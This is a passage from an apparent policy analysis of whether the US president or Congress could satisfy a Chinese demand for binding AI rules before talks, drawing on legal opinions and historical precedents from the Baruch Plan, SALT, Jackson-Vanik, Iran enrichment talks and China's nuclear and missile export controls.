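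OSTP had a particular problem because the 1979 science agreement named it the American body responsible for coordinating with China. Its director, John Holdren, co-chaired a joint commission with Chinese officials and a separate dialogue on innovation policy. OSTP asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Holdren could continue in both roles.

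The office answered in September 2011 that he could. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority over the time, scope and objectives of international negotiations, and over who represents the United States in them. Congress controls spending, the office said, but may not use that power to control what it could not regulate directly. The office extended this protection to work that supports diplomacy, including staff preparation, travel, translation, and small gifts and meals for Chinese visitors. It treated the amendment's unconstitutional applications as severed and the rest as still in force.

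On this view, Congress could not make AI legislation a condition for talks, because it would then be deciding when the president may talk to China and about what. For the same reason, it could not order a reluctant president to begin talks. But the president could adopt the condition himself by announcing that he would not negotiate until Congress had passed an AI law.

The opposing view starts from the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, applied the amendment as written. According to GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, OSTP had no money it could lawfully spend on the innovation dialogue or a broader US-China dialogue. GAO concluded that by taking part, OSTP had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend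 more than Congress has appropriated. The Washington Times (2011) reported that at a House hearing in November 2011, a GAO lawyer repeated that OSTP had violated the provision, while Holdren defended himself by citing the Justice Department's advice.

Each office gave the answer that favoured its own branch of government, and neither opinion has the authority of a court ruling. Both positions also become implausible if taken far enough. If Congress may attach any condition to money, it can take over every presidential power, since exercising any of them costs money. The president, for his part, could escape limits on much ordinary cooperation by calling it diplomacy if he were free to ignore any condition that affects diplomacy. The Justice Department's position is strongest where Congress has funded an agency's diplomatic work generally and then forbidden it to talk to one country. It is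 weaker where Congress has provided no money, a case the opinion repeatedly sets aside.

In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law about passports because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states. But the justices declined to endorse the executive's broader claim to exclusive authority over all diplomatic relations, which leaves open whether an AI version of the Wolf Amendment would be constitutional. The question might never reach a court, because few people could show the personal injury needed to sue over a diplomatic meeting. Criminal enforcement would also be unlikely, since the Justice Department would have to prosecute officials for following its own advice.

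Congress has much more control over what happens after the talks. The Justice Department accepted that Congress may restrict how the executive carries out an agreement and change its effect in American law. In its example, Congress could refuse to fund a conference on how American businesses should meet energy-efficiency targets, even if OSTP had negotiated those targets with China. Congress could also refuse to pay for inspectors whom a president had promised to send into American AI companies. If Congress wanted domestic rules first, it could warn both governments that it would not fund or implement an agreement reached before those rules were in place.

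### What a president could offer alone

A president could use an executive order, which is an instruction to federal agencies, to supply some of the proof demanded in the Chinese essay. But an order that affects private companies needs a basis in the Constitution or in a power Congress has already granted. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that he lacked the authority.

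Existing statutes give a president some power over AI developers. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. In June 2026 his administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which showed how quickly the executive can bind a developer. But the power to decide who may use a model is different from the power to send an auditor into the company that made it.

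With an executive order, a president could therefore show a rival that a rule is in force on the day the talks open. But the rule might not last as long as any agreement, because the next president could cancel it without asking Congress. An order also could not create new criminal penalties or a new regulator with its own budget. A developer could ask a court to block any part of the order that exceeded the statute it relied on. A president could also write audit requirements into federal contracts, but these would bind only the companies that wanted the contracts.

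A voluntary accord between the White House and the developers could include audits that no statute authorises, but it would be the weakest answer to the Chinese demand. A company could withdraw when the audits became inconvenient, and a competitor that had not signed would have no obligations. Regulators might be able to punish a company that lied to customers about keeping its promises, but not one that openly stopped keeping them. An accord would not prove that rules bind American companies, though it might still persuade Beijing to talk if Beijing mainly wanted a gesture.

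The president could also promise audits directly to China in an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate for approval. The 1979 science agreement took this form. If the promise were legally binding, international law would require the United States to keep it even if Congress refused to authorise the audits. But Congress could override the agreement in American law by passing a later statute, as it can with a treaty. China would then have a valid complaint against the United States, but it would not get the audits.

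### How China's leadership binds its companies

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles, because the Communist Party directs both the legislature and the ministries. The ministries can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature, as the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies did for generative AI services in 2023. Regulators can also act against a single company at short notice. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. If Washington demanded audits of Chinese developers before talks, Beijing could probably order them long before Congress could pass an equivalent law.

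The order would give Washington a weaker guarantee, though, because China has no independent court that could make the party follow an audit rule it had decided to ignore. A ministry could also stop applying the rule without announcing it. An American president can neglect to enforce a statute too, but he cannot repeal it alone, and members of Congress, journalists and the auditors could say publicly that the inspections had stopped.

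## Earlier cases in which talks or treaties were made conditional

A government may lawfully demand regulation before talks and still get neither the regulation nor the talks. Four disputes between 1946 and 2013 show how rivals responded to earlier conditions and how long the side that set them kept them in place. The United States was a party to all four, three with the Soviet Union over atomic energy, strategic missiles and emigration, and one with Iran over uranium enrichment.

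In 1969 and 2006, Washington withheld talks. In 1946 and 1974, the two governments were already talking, and the dispute was about what one side had to do before receiving the benefits of an agreement.

### Atomic energy, 1946

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, opened the first meeting of the twelve-state United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 with a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy only once the system of control was agreed, in operation and backed by punishments. The plan would also have barred the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect violators.

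Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft convention, which he restated at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop producing and storing them, and destroy all stocks within three months of the convention's entry into force. Only the United States had any stocks. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study prepared for Congress, a second Soviet resolution proposed a committee to examine how to ensure that states complied.

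Gromyko's draft also required every party to pass domestic laws, within six months of the convention's entry into force, that severely punished anyone who violated it. This is the closest parallel in the 1946 talks to China's demand about American AI companies, but the laws were a duty under the treaty, not a precondition for negotiating. The deadlines also favoured Moscow, since the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs three months before the Soviet penal law was due.

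Each government would have enforced its own law. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of the debate, describes Gromyko defending the principle that nations would punish violators within their own borders. He later denied relying on national punishment alone. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports him as saying that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

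Gromyko's best argument for putting prohibition before control was that governments must first decide what control is for. He told the Security Council in 1948 that control would be futile without a prohibition to enforce. Baruch had already objected that earlier attempts at simple renunciation had failed. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, cited the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons. Thirty countries had signed it, and all the major states had gone on researching those weapons. Gromyko replied that governments still sign treaties even though any treaty can be broken. But a government that secretly kept a few atomic bombs after its rivals had destroyed theirs would gain far more than it could by breaking most other treaties.

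The order of steps was a problem from the start of the 1946 talks on atomic energy. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) recounts that in July the Australian chairman of a subcommittee listed three disagreements that had to be settled before anyone could draft a plan. The first was whether to negotiate a ban on atomic weapons by itself or only as part of a general plan with effective controls. Scientists from all twelve countries then studied whether control was technically possible, and found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet member voted for their report, with the reservation that the information behind it was limited, but this technical agreement did not settle who should go first.

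While the talks were under way, the United States passed a strict domestic law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Harry Truman signed on 1 August, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. Under the act, a new federal commission owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. Private persons needed the commission's authorisation to make atomic weapons. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

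The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was far stricter than any proposed AI audit law, yet it did not satisfy the Soviet Union. It restricted companies and individuals but let the government make bombs with the president's consent, and those were the bombs the Soviet Union feared. A law on AI developers could address more of a rival's fears, because private companies build the most capable models, but it would not limit how an army uses them.

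Two other provisions dealt with foreign relations. One let any later treaty override conflicting parts of the Act. The other barred the commission from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress had declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards were in place. This wrote part of Baruch's order into American law, so negotiators could not share such information early as a gesture of goodwill. The restriction applied to allies too, and Wu notes that it made the wartime agreements on atomic cooperation with Britain, as the British interpreted them, illegal to carry out. She thinks the Act's civilian control and treaty clause may have made the United States look ready for international control, while its secrecy rules may have raised doubts about whether the country would ever give up its monopoly.

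Neither the American nor the Soviet government badly needed a deal. Two of Washington's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. That was a reason to negotiate early, but the United States relied more on the bomb as it sent its troops home. Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, so he could expect to end the American monopoly without American help.

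Soviet cables from the autumn of 1946 show that Stalin was ready to change his public position. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later. David Holloway, who describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), cautions that this does not mean the two men thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years after the cables, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. If Gromyko was right, reversing the order of the steps would not have saved the talks.

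At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption. In the autumn of 1948, the Soviet delegation dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before controls and offered to bring the ban and a control convention into force at the same time. The Western majority still rejected the proposed controls as too weak, which suggests that the order was only part of the disagreement.

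The UN suspended the talks in November 1949, with neither side having met the other's condition. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, so it was too late to reach an agreement while only one country had the bomb. By the American government's later count, the US stockpile had grown from 9 weapons in 1946 to 170.

### Strategic arms, 1969

On the day Richard Nixon took office, 20 January 1969, the Soviet Foreign Ministry announced that it was ready to discuss limits on strategic missiles. Lyndon Johnson had been about to announce such talks the previous August, but called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. A week after his inauguration, Nixon told reporters that he wanted the talks held "in a way and at a time" that would promote progress on political problems, and gave the Middle East as an example. In a letter of 4 February to his secretaries of state and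 defence and the director of the CIA, he wrote that the two countries could not cooperate for long in one place while confronting each other in another.

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, made the idea of "linkage" between diplomatic issues famous. *White House Years* (1979), his memoir, distinguishes two kinds. A negotiator may deliberately use one issue as leverage on another. Linkage may also exist whether or not anyone intends it, because a great power's actions in one region affect how others treat it elsewhere.

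Nixon's condition for arms talks concerned Soviet conduct abroad, mainly in Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin, not Soviet domestic law. Washington never published a list of the steps that would be enough, so Nixon could declare himself satisfied at any time, but Moscow had little idea of what he wanted. Kissinger made the most specific offer privately in April. He proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Cyrus Vance, a former deputy defence secretary, go to Moscow to open the arms talks and meet a North Vietnamese representative there at the same time. The Soviet government never took up the offer.

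Nixon and Kissinger kept to the condition for about five months. In June the secretary of state, William Rogers, told Dobrynin that the United States was ready to begin that summer, although the war in Vietnam was continuing and talks on the Middle East had not produced a settlement. Moscow then took about four months, until October, to agree to a date. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November, nearly ten months after the Soviet offer.

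Even in the first five months, linkage was only part of the reason for the delay. The new administration was also reviewing its negotiating position and might have waited until early summer anyway. The Soviet delay has no agreed explanation, although Moscow had a serious border conflict with China that year.

Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders wanted the talks more than Nixon did, so he expected concessions in return for them. But pressure within the United States weakened his position. Rogers's department and many members of Congress wanted the talks to start. In August the Senate came within one vote of blocking a new missile defence system, and many of the system's opponents preferred to negotiate limits first. In the earlier model, the side demanding a precondition gives way if it prefers unconditional talks to no talks, and much of Washington plainly had that preference.

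Kissinger believed linkage achieved more later. He gave it some of the credit for the 1971 agreement on access to Berlin, which the four occupying powers reached while the arms talks were under way. By then each side could see what it would lose if the other walked away, whereas in early 1969 the United States was withholding only a first meeting.

The delay may have done the most harm to efforts to limit multiple warheads. In August 1968 the United States had begun flight-testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Such warheads are easiest to ban before testing is complete, because satellites can count missiles but not the warheads inside them. The tests went on through 1969, and the first missiles entered service in 1970. The agreements that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 did not restrict multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union later deployed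 its own. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through the implications of multiple warheads more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

An earlier start might not have changed this. The Pentagon wanted the new warheads, and when the two sides discussed a ban in 1970, each attached terms the other was unlikely to accept. But waiting used up some of the time when a ban would have been easiest to check.

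### Emigration and trade, 1972 to 1979

The Jackson-Vanik amendment is the clearest case of a demand about a rival's domestic rules. In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a heavy exit tax on emigrants with higher education, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Two months later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The United States promised to give Soviet goods the same low tariffs as those of most other countries (most-favoured-nation treatment), but only Congress could grant this status.

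Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wrote the amendment that became section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974. It denied lower tariffs and government-backed credits to any country with a state-run economy that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave. The president could waive the ban for a country if he had received assurances about its future emigration practices. The condition did not hold up diplomacy, and Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a new arms treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974.

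The Soviet Union made concessions before the Jackson-Vanik amendment became law. By the spring of 1973 it had stopped collecting the exit tax, and nearly 35,000 Jews left that year. Kissinger, who opposed the amendment, obtained private Soviet assurances that officials would not obstruct or punish people who applied to emigrate. He and Jackson exchanged letters about these assurances on 18 October 1974. Jackson's letter set a benchmark of 60,000 visas a year, although Kissinger's had given no number, and Jackson announced the benchmark to reporters at the White House the same day.

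Gromyko, by now foreign minister, protested in a letter to Kissinger on 26 October that the exchange gave a distorted picture of the Soviet position, and said the number of people who wanted to leave was falling. Kissinger did not tell Congress about the letter. The Soviet news agency published it on 18 December, two days before Congress gave final approval to the Trade Act. Ford signed the Act on 3 January 1975. On 10 January the Soviet government told Washington that it would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force, and Kissinger announced the decision four days later.

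The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American campaign group, counted the Jews who left the Soviet Union each year. Other counts differ by a few hundred.

| Year | Jewish emigrants |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 |
| 1974 | 20,628 |
| 1975 | 13,221 |
| 1976 | 14,261 |
| 1977 | 16,736 |
| 1978 | 28,864 |
| 1979 | 51,320 |

Critics of the amendment, including Kissinger, blame it for the fall in emigration. They argue that quiet diplomacy had raised emigration from about 1,000 in 1970 to its 1973 level, and that public pressure then made it humiliating for Soviet leaders to keep cooperating. In late 1974, Moscow objected to Jackson presenting its assurances as a public commitment, which supports the point about humiliation.

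But emigration fell by 41% in 1974, before the amendment became law. The pending bill might have caused some of the fall, though it had also been pending in 1973, when far more people left. The war between Israel and its neighbours in October 1973 probably made some people less willing to move there. In a separate law, passed within weeks of the amendment, Congress limited new government-backed export credits for the Soviet Union to 300 million dollars over four years. Soviet planners wanted credits to pay for Western machinery, so this limit may have done as much as the emigration clause to make the trade agreement worthless to them.

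The rise after 1976 is equally hard to assign to one cause. Emigration tripled between 1977 and 1979 although the amendment had not changed. Its supporters think Soviet leaders were trying to earn a waiver. Others point to the new arms treaty, which those leaders wanted the Senate to approve. Laurie Salitan, in *Politics and Nationality in Contemporary Soviet-Jewish Emigration* (1992), argued that Soviet domestic considerations explained the changes better than relations with Washington did. After the invasion of Afghanistan, emigration dropped to about 21,000 in 1980 and then to almost nothing. These events were too close together for seven annual totals to show the effect of each.

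The same law produced different results elsewhere. Romania accepted the waiver procedure in 1975 and Hungary in 1978, and both received the lower tariffs. China received them in 1980, subject to annual American review for the next two decades. These governments gained more from American trade, in proportion to their economies, than the Soviet Union did, and Jackson did not announce a quota for any of them at the White House, as he had for the Soviet Union. A Chinese government has therefore tolerated an American condition on its domestic rules when the benefit was large and the required assurances were modest.

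Both sides lost money when the 1972 agreement failed. Soviet exporters kept paying higher tariffs. Moscow had agreed to pay the United States 722 million dollars to settle debts from the Second World War, but had made all except the first 48 million depend on lower tariffs, so the United States lost most of the settlement. The condition also stayed in law long after Russia met it. An American president certified in 1994 that Russia let its citizens leave freely, but Congress did not exempt Russia from the amendment until 2012. A rival asked to meet a condition in an American statute could reasonably ask how it would get the condition removed after complying.

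### Uranium enrichment, 2006 to 2013

On 31 May 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, said the United States would join Britain, France and Germany in their talks with Iran as soon as Iran "fully and verifiably" suspended uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. Enrichment uses centrifuges to spin uranium gas and raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be made into a bomb.

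This demand concerned the state's own conduct, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check at known sites. Two months later the UN Security Council made suspension a legal obligation. China's demand of August 2026 lacks both advantages, because no international body inspects AI developers and no resolution requires either country to regulate them.

Iran had already suspended enrichment during its talks with the Europeans between 2003 and 2005, and thought it had received little in return. A second suspension would have delayed its programme and conceded, before any bargaining, what the other side most wanted. In 2006 Iran was also earning well from high oil prices and faced no UN sanctions, so it had little need for a deal. Washington wanted to stop the programme and had more to lose as the programme grew.

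Iran did not suspend uranium enrichment, and the United States dropped the condition in stages. In July 2008 George W. Bush sent a senior diplomat, William Burns, to one meeting with the Iranians in Geneva, although they were still enriching. In April 2009 Barack Obama's administration said it would take part in all future talks without requiring suspension first. It continued to demand an end to enrichment as an outcome of the talks until 2013, when American diplomats at secret meetings in Oman indicated they could consider a limited Iranian enrichment programme. Under an interim agreement reached on 24 November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5% and stopped installing centrifuges, but continued enriching at lower levels.

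When Rice made her offer, Iran had one working cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges. The IAEA counted 5,537 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant in February 2009, two months before the United States dropped the condition. In November 2013 it counted about 19,000 at that plant and a second one at Fordow, about half of them enriching uranium.

Iran installed a little over a quarter of the new centrifuges while the condition was in force and nearly three-quarters after Washington had abandoned it. Critics of the precondition often compare only the first and last centrifuge counts, which hides this difference. Unconditional talks did not stop the growth either. The early ones failed, and there were long gaps between rounds. Because of the precondition, Washington probably missed the chance to negotiate a ceiling while Iran had hundreds of machines, though nobody can be sure Iran would have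 accepted one.

Defenders of the policy answer that Iran had no reason to compromise in 2006 and that sanctions needed time to give it one. The timing partly supports them. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. The Security Council's first sanctions in December 2006 also gave later, harsher measures a legal basis.

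The years of pressure on Iran may well have been necessary for the nuclear agreement, but most of that pressure did not depend on refusing to negotiate. The European oil embargo and the toughest American banking sanctions took effect in 2012, three years after the United States dropped its precondition. In his memoir *The Back Channel* (2019), Burns argued that the offer to negotiate made it easier to win other governments' support for sanctions, because Iran could no longer blame the deadlock on Washington.

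The final agreement of July 2015 allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. That was far fewer than it had in 2013, but about thirty times as many as it had when the United States first set the condition.

### What the comparison supports

The United States backed down in both cases where it had withheld the talks themselves. Nixon held out for about five months and the Bush and Obama administrations for almost three years. In each case officials came to think that talks without the condition were better than no talks, and the president could drop the condition without anyone's permission. Ford could not do so in 1975. He disliked the Jackson-Vanik amendment, but only Congress could repeal it, and he could not waive it without assurances that Moscow refused to give.

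| Case | What was demanded | Domestic law or conduct | Who needed the deal more | Was the demand met? | What the delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | US: working international control before it gave up its bombs. USSR: a ban and destruction of stocks before control | Mostly state conduct; the Soviet draft added national penal laws | Neither clearly; both could rely on their own bombs or bomb programme | No, on either side | The chance to agree before a second country had the bomb |
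| Strategic arms, 1969 | Soviet help on Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin | Conduct abroad | Moscow, in Kissinger's view; pressure at home weakened Washington | No; the US dropped it after about five months | Some of the time in which multiple warheads were easiest to ban |
| Jackson-Vanik, 1974 | Freer emigration in return for lower tariffs and credits | Domestic law and practice | Moscow wanted credits, but not at the price of a public commitment | Partly, before the law passed; Moscow then rejected the trade agreement | Trade, and most of a war-debt settlement |
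| Iran, 2006 to 2013 | A halt to enrichment before the US joined talks | State conduct | Washington at first; Iran more so after 2012 | No; the US dropped it in 2009 | Growth from 164 centrifuges to 5,537 by early 2009 and about 19,000 by late 2013 |

These four cases cannot show how often preconditions fail, because they are famous partly for having gone badly. Historians pay less attention to conditions that the other side quietly meets. Preconditions have also succeeded. From 1975 the United States refused to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) until it recognised Israel's right to exist and accepted two Security Council resolutions. In December 1988 the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, did both and renounced terrorism, and the United States opened a dialogue the same day. A different choice of cases could make preconditions look much more effective. The four also leave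 out deals that traded export licences for controls on firms, and climate negotiations, in which some governments refused to bind themselves before their rivals did.

The cases also cannot show what would have happened without the conditions. Stalin might have built his bomb under any proposal, and Iran might have expanded its programme even if talks had begun earlier. Nor are the cases independent, because three of them involved the same two governments and some of the same people. Gromyko negotiated in two and Kissinger in two.

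These cases also match the AI case only loosely. The United States set most of the earlier conditions, whereas a Chinese account addressed the August 2026 demand to Washington. Apart from the penal laws in Gromyko's draft, which never took effect, none of the earlier demands required a government to regulate private companies. Unlike Stalin or Iran's leaders, an American president trying to meet the Chinese demand would need the cooperation of Congress and of companies that can sue.

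## Earlier exchanges of export controls for oversight of firms

No government in those four disputes wrote lasting rules for its companies at a rival's request, but China did so twice between 1997 and 2002. It regulated nuclear exports while seeking access to American reactors, and missile exports after Washington had agreed to consider resuming launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets.

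These rules covered only what Chinese firms sold abroad, but a law on AI developers would also govern how companies test their models and who may inspect them. The nuclear exchange is still the closest precedent for China's August 2026 demand, because one rival regulated its own firms to get a benefit from the other.

### The conditions Congress set in 1985

American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Talks with China on an agreement began in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Washington worried mainly that China was helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Officials initialled a text during Ronald Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, but took another 15 months to clarify what China meant when it promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons.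 The two governments signed on 23 July 1985.

Most of the clarification was oral. Edward Markey, a congressman who opposed the agreement, said that an American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and that Chinese officials had nodded but not signed. A State Department official later confirmed to a House committee that China had promised only orally to require safeguards on its exports, meaning the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

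Congress approved the agreement that December but set conditions on exports. Its *Public Law 99-183* (1985) barred export licences until the president had sent a report on China's nonproliferation record and certified three things, and Congress had then been in session for 30 days. The first was that arrangements for visits and exchanges of information would keep American supplies in peaceful use. The second was that China had given more information about its policies and was not violating an American ban on nuclear trade with countries that help others acquire nuclear weapons. The third was that the United States remained free to refuse if China asked to enrich or reprocess American fuel.

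The law did not require China to regulate its companies. That idea came later, as negotiators worked out what would let a president sign the certificate about China's nuclear exports.

China had tried to stop Washington from changing the terms. Under the agreement, neither side may use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, writes that China reportedly asked for this to avoid later confrontations over revised American export rules. But Congress's resolution made every export subject to the American law in force at the time.

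Congress changed the terms after Chinese troops killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989. It suspended nuclear cooperation with China, and a law of February 1990 also required the president to certify that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them. He had to report, too, either that China had made progress on political reform or that lifting the suspension was in the American national interest. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush signed the certificates, so for more than twelve years American companies could not use the agreement, although it was in force.

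### China's nuclear export rules of 1997

Serious negotiations on meeting the conditions began in 1995. At a House hearing in February 1998, the State Department's Robert Einhorn explained why control of companies had become central (House Committee on International Relations, *Implementation of the U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 1998). China had supplied ring magnets, a fairly simple part, to a Pakistani uranium enrichment plant that international inspectors did not visit. Einhorn thought the case had embarrassed Beijing, because it meant that China was either deliberately helping Pakistan's programme or unable to control its own exporters.

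Over the next two years the two governments moved in turn:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 May 1996 | China promises not to assist nuclear facilities that are outside international safeguards |
| 27 May 1997 | China's State Council, its cabinet, issues an interim circular on nuclear exports |
| September 1997 | China issues detailed nuclear export regulations with a list of controlled items |
| 16 October 1997 | China joins the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters |
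| 29 October 1997 | Bill Clinton, meeting Jiang Zemin in Washington, announces that he will certify China |
| 12 January 1998 | Clinton signs the certificates |
| 18 March 1998 | The congressional review period ends |
| 10 June 1998 | China issues regulations on dual-use nuclear items, which have both civilian and weapons uses |

According to the State Department's *China's Record on Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1998), China's September regulations incorporated the "trigger list" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that China had not joined. Because that list was published, American officials could compare it with China's line by line, and Einhorn testified that they had found the two "substantively identical". The officials were still translating the interim list of dual-use items.

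According to the State Department's *China's Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998), China's representative on the Zangger Committee said the system required buyers to use Chinese nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes, accept international safeguards and get China's consent before passing anything on. He said Chinese officials could also block the export of an unlisted item if they had reason to think it might contribute to proliferation.

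China also gave up business with Iran. It suspended the sale of two power reactors, which Einhorn thought could have been worth more than a billion dollars, and cancelled a uranium conversion plant. It promised in a confidential letter not to start any new nuclear projects there. Einhorn said the Clinton administration had in effect asked China to choose between cooperating with Iran and cooperating with the United States.

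Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the Chinese decrees contained no penalties, and that China did not let American officials check how Chinese buyers used sensitive American goods after delivery. He also wanted China to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sold nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Einhorn replied that neither American law nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty required this of China, and that Beijing was unwilling to disrupt a reactor it was already building in Pakistan.

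Some members of Congress wanted China to make progress on missiles and chemical weapons too before the agreement took effect. Einhorn objected that this would be "moving the goal posts". He said China had taken hard steps because it expected the United States to keep its side of the bargain, and that a new demand would leave it little reason to take more. His argument was strong because a statute already set the conditions, and they concerned only nuclear exports.

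Gilman got part of what he wanted within months. Cupitt and Murayama note in *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China* (1998) that Clinton's visit to China that June produced a long-sought mechanism for checking who was using American dual-use goods and for what.

### What the certification delivered

Clinton (1998), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, explicitly connected the Chinese rules to the American benefit. He gave the pledge of May 1996, the circular of May 1997 and the regulations of September 1997 as recent examples of the information behind his certificate on China's nuclear exports.

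After he signed, opponents in Congress could no longer rely on a president's refusal to sign. They had to pass a resolution of disapproval and probably find two-thirds majorities to override his veto. In November 1997 the House had voted 393 to 29 to extend the review period from 30 days to 120, but the extension did not become law and Congress let the 30 days run out.

Trade began slowly. In June 2000 the State Department notified Congress of a licence to export tantalite ore, the first it had reported under a 1998 law requiring such notice. By then the Energy Department had held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology. The United States wanted one general assurance from China that it would not pass American technology to other countries, but China offered assurances case by case. The two governments did not agree on a procedure until September 2003.

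Westinghouse bid for four reactors in 2005 and signed the contract in 2007, at an announced value of $8 billion. The contract came nine years after the certification and 22 years after the agreement was signed. A government that regulates its companies to get a benefit should therefore expect to keep negotiating the details, even after the other side has declared the conditions met.

American officials stressed that they could take the benefit away. The agreement made China eligible for exports but guaranteed none, and Einhorn said the United States could withhold new licences and revoke old ones. That power was greatest before anything was delivered. Westinghouse agreed to transfer its reactor design so that Chinese firms could eventually build the plants themselves. By 2015 those firms had developed a larger version and planned to export it. The United States could still have stopped shipments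 of parts, but not taken back what Chinese engineers had learned.

The Chinese government's conduct improved more than that of Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no sign of nuclear cooperation with Iran by either the government or Chinese firms. State-owned companies also improved, but private firms continued to sell dual-use goods to weapons programmes. In 2015 a senior State Department official told the Senate that China still lacked the political commitment, the enforcement staff and some of the laws it needed to control such exports.

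China also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, apparently against the Group's guidelines. This did not breach the bargain, because China had not promised in 1997 to stop such sales.

Not every change resulted from the American offer. China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and it could buy reactors from France, Russia or Canada. Einhorn thought Beijing had chosen cooperation with the United States for broad reasons, "not necessarily for any dollar reasons". The American conditions were probably the main influence on when China issued its rules and what they contained.

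Two differences made the nuclear case easier than the demand of August 2026. Washington withheld trade but kept talking, so negotiators could spend two and a half years working out together what China had to do. China's State Council could also issue the regulations without waiting for a legislature.

### The missile understanding of November 2000

The second exchange was looser. The United States had stopped reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets in February 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. The State Department had determined that Chinese organisations had supplied missile equipment to Pakistan and Iran, which American law required the administration to punish with sanctions unless it waived them.

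Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reproduces the statements the two governments made on 21 November. China's Foreign Ministry said China did not intend to help any country, "in any way", to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these as missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. It promised to publish a list of missile-related items, including dual-use ones, and to require a licence to export anything on it.

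Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that, "in exchange", the United States would waive the sanctions on Chinese organisations for past transfers only, process satellite licences again and resume talks on extending a 1995 agreement on commercial launches. The United States imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients.

American officials could resume work on licences at once, but China promised its list only "at an early date". The list had no fixed model. China said it would take other countries' practices into account, and the State Department expected controls "largely equivalent" to those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 32 countries that restrict missile exports.

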